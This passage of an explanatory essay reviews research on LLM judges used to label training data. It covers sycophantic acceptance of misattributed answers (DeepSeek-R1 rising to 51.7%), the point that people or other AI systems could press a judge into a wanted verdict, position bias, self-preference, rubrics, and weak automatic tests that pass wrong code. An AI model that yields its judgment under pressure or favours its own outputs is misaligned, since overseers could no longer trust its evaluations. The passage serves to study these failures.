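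Wu also repeated the misattribution test with the model's choice left in the conversation but its explanation removed. Acceptance of the misattributed choice rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost always detected the error with or without their explanation, and one did better without it. The paper's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%", which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the models as a whole.

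These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. An LLM judge that labels each pair in a fresh conversation never receives such a reply. The results matter more when people or other AI systems can argue with a judge before it gives its final label, because they could get the verdict they want by insisting on it.

### Order, self-preference and agreement with people

LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position. He et al. therefore had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the agreement. This cancels a constant preference for one position but doubles the number of judgments.

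A judge may also favour its own answers, which is a direct failure of independence. A high win rate for its own answers doesn't prove this, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a panel of three other language models gives them. Against a Llama model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time and the panel preferred them 54.5%, so there was no sign of self-preference.

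Self-preference was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Rewriting all the answers in the same style reduced self-preference for some judges. However, the panel agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 items, and subtracting its verdicts can't reveal a preference that all the language models share.

A judge can also score answers consistently without agreeing with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models each scored 300 answers three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.275 and 0.340. A very weak model wrote the answers, so the results may not apply to judges that compare good answers.

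Other LLM judges agree well with people. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three doctoral students and six language models to judge 300 pairs of Chinese answers. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs, a student and a model on 74% to 90%, and two models on 90% to 96%. For these questions, a model could replace one of the students with little loss of agreement. But the models agreed with one another more than with the students, so using more of them may add little independent judgment.

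Jin and colleagues then trained models on data that GPT-4 had labelled. These did better than models trained on other open datasets, including one 180 times larger. The prompts and answers were also new, so the experiment shows that the whole method improved the models but doesn't isolate the effect of the AI labels.

### Rubrics and automatic checks

With a rubric, people set general criteria instead of judging individual answers. For the user who wants to leave a steady job and open a café, a rubric might give two points for discussing savings, one for mentioning the lease and three for leaving the decision to the user. A language model then checks each item and adds up the points. Whoever wrote the rubric decided that leaving the decision to the user matters three times as much as mentioning the lease. If that weighting is wrong, it affects every answer the rubric grades.

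A language model can also write the rubric, but in the 2026 work on research reports it learned to do so from people's preferences. *Rubric Dropout* shows that rubrics can improve a model for a time, but developers need a separate measure to know when to stop training. If they use human preference labels for this, the labels still have to be stable, independent and informed.

A program can check mathematics or code without a labeller judging each answer. It returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The verdict is repeatable and inexpensive, and the policy can't change it by sounding confident.

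A check covers only what somebody put into it. Suppose a model is asked to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests use 2023 and 2024. A function that accepts every year divisible by four will pass, even though it wrongly accepts 1900. The person who adds 1900 to the tests is making an informed judgment about what correct code must do. Similarly, a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks to a lucky guess unless somebody decides to check the reasoning too.

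Automatic checks also influence which abilities developers train, because a correct proof or a working program is easier to reward than a tactful reply to somebody who has failed an exam. A developer who trains mainly on checkable tasks has chosen what the model should become good at, even if no labeller compares two of its answers.
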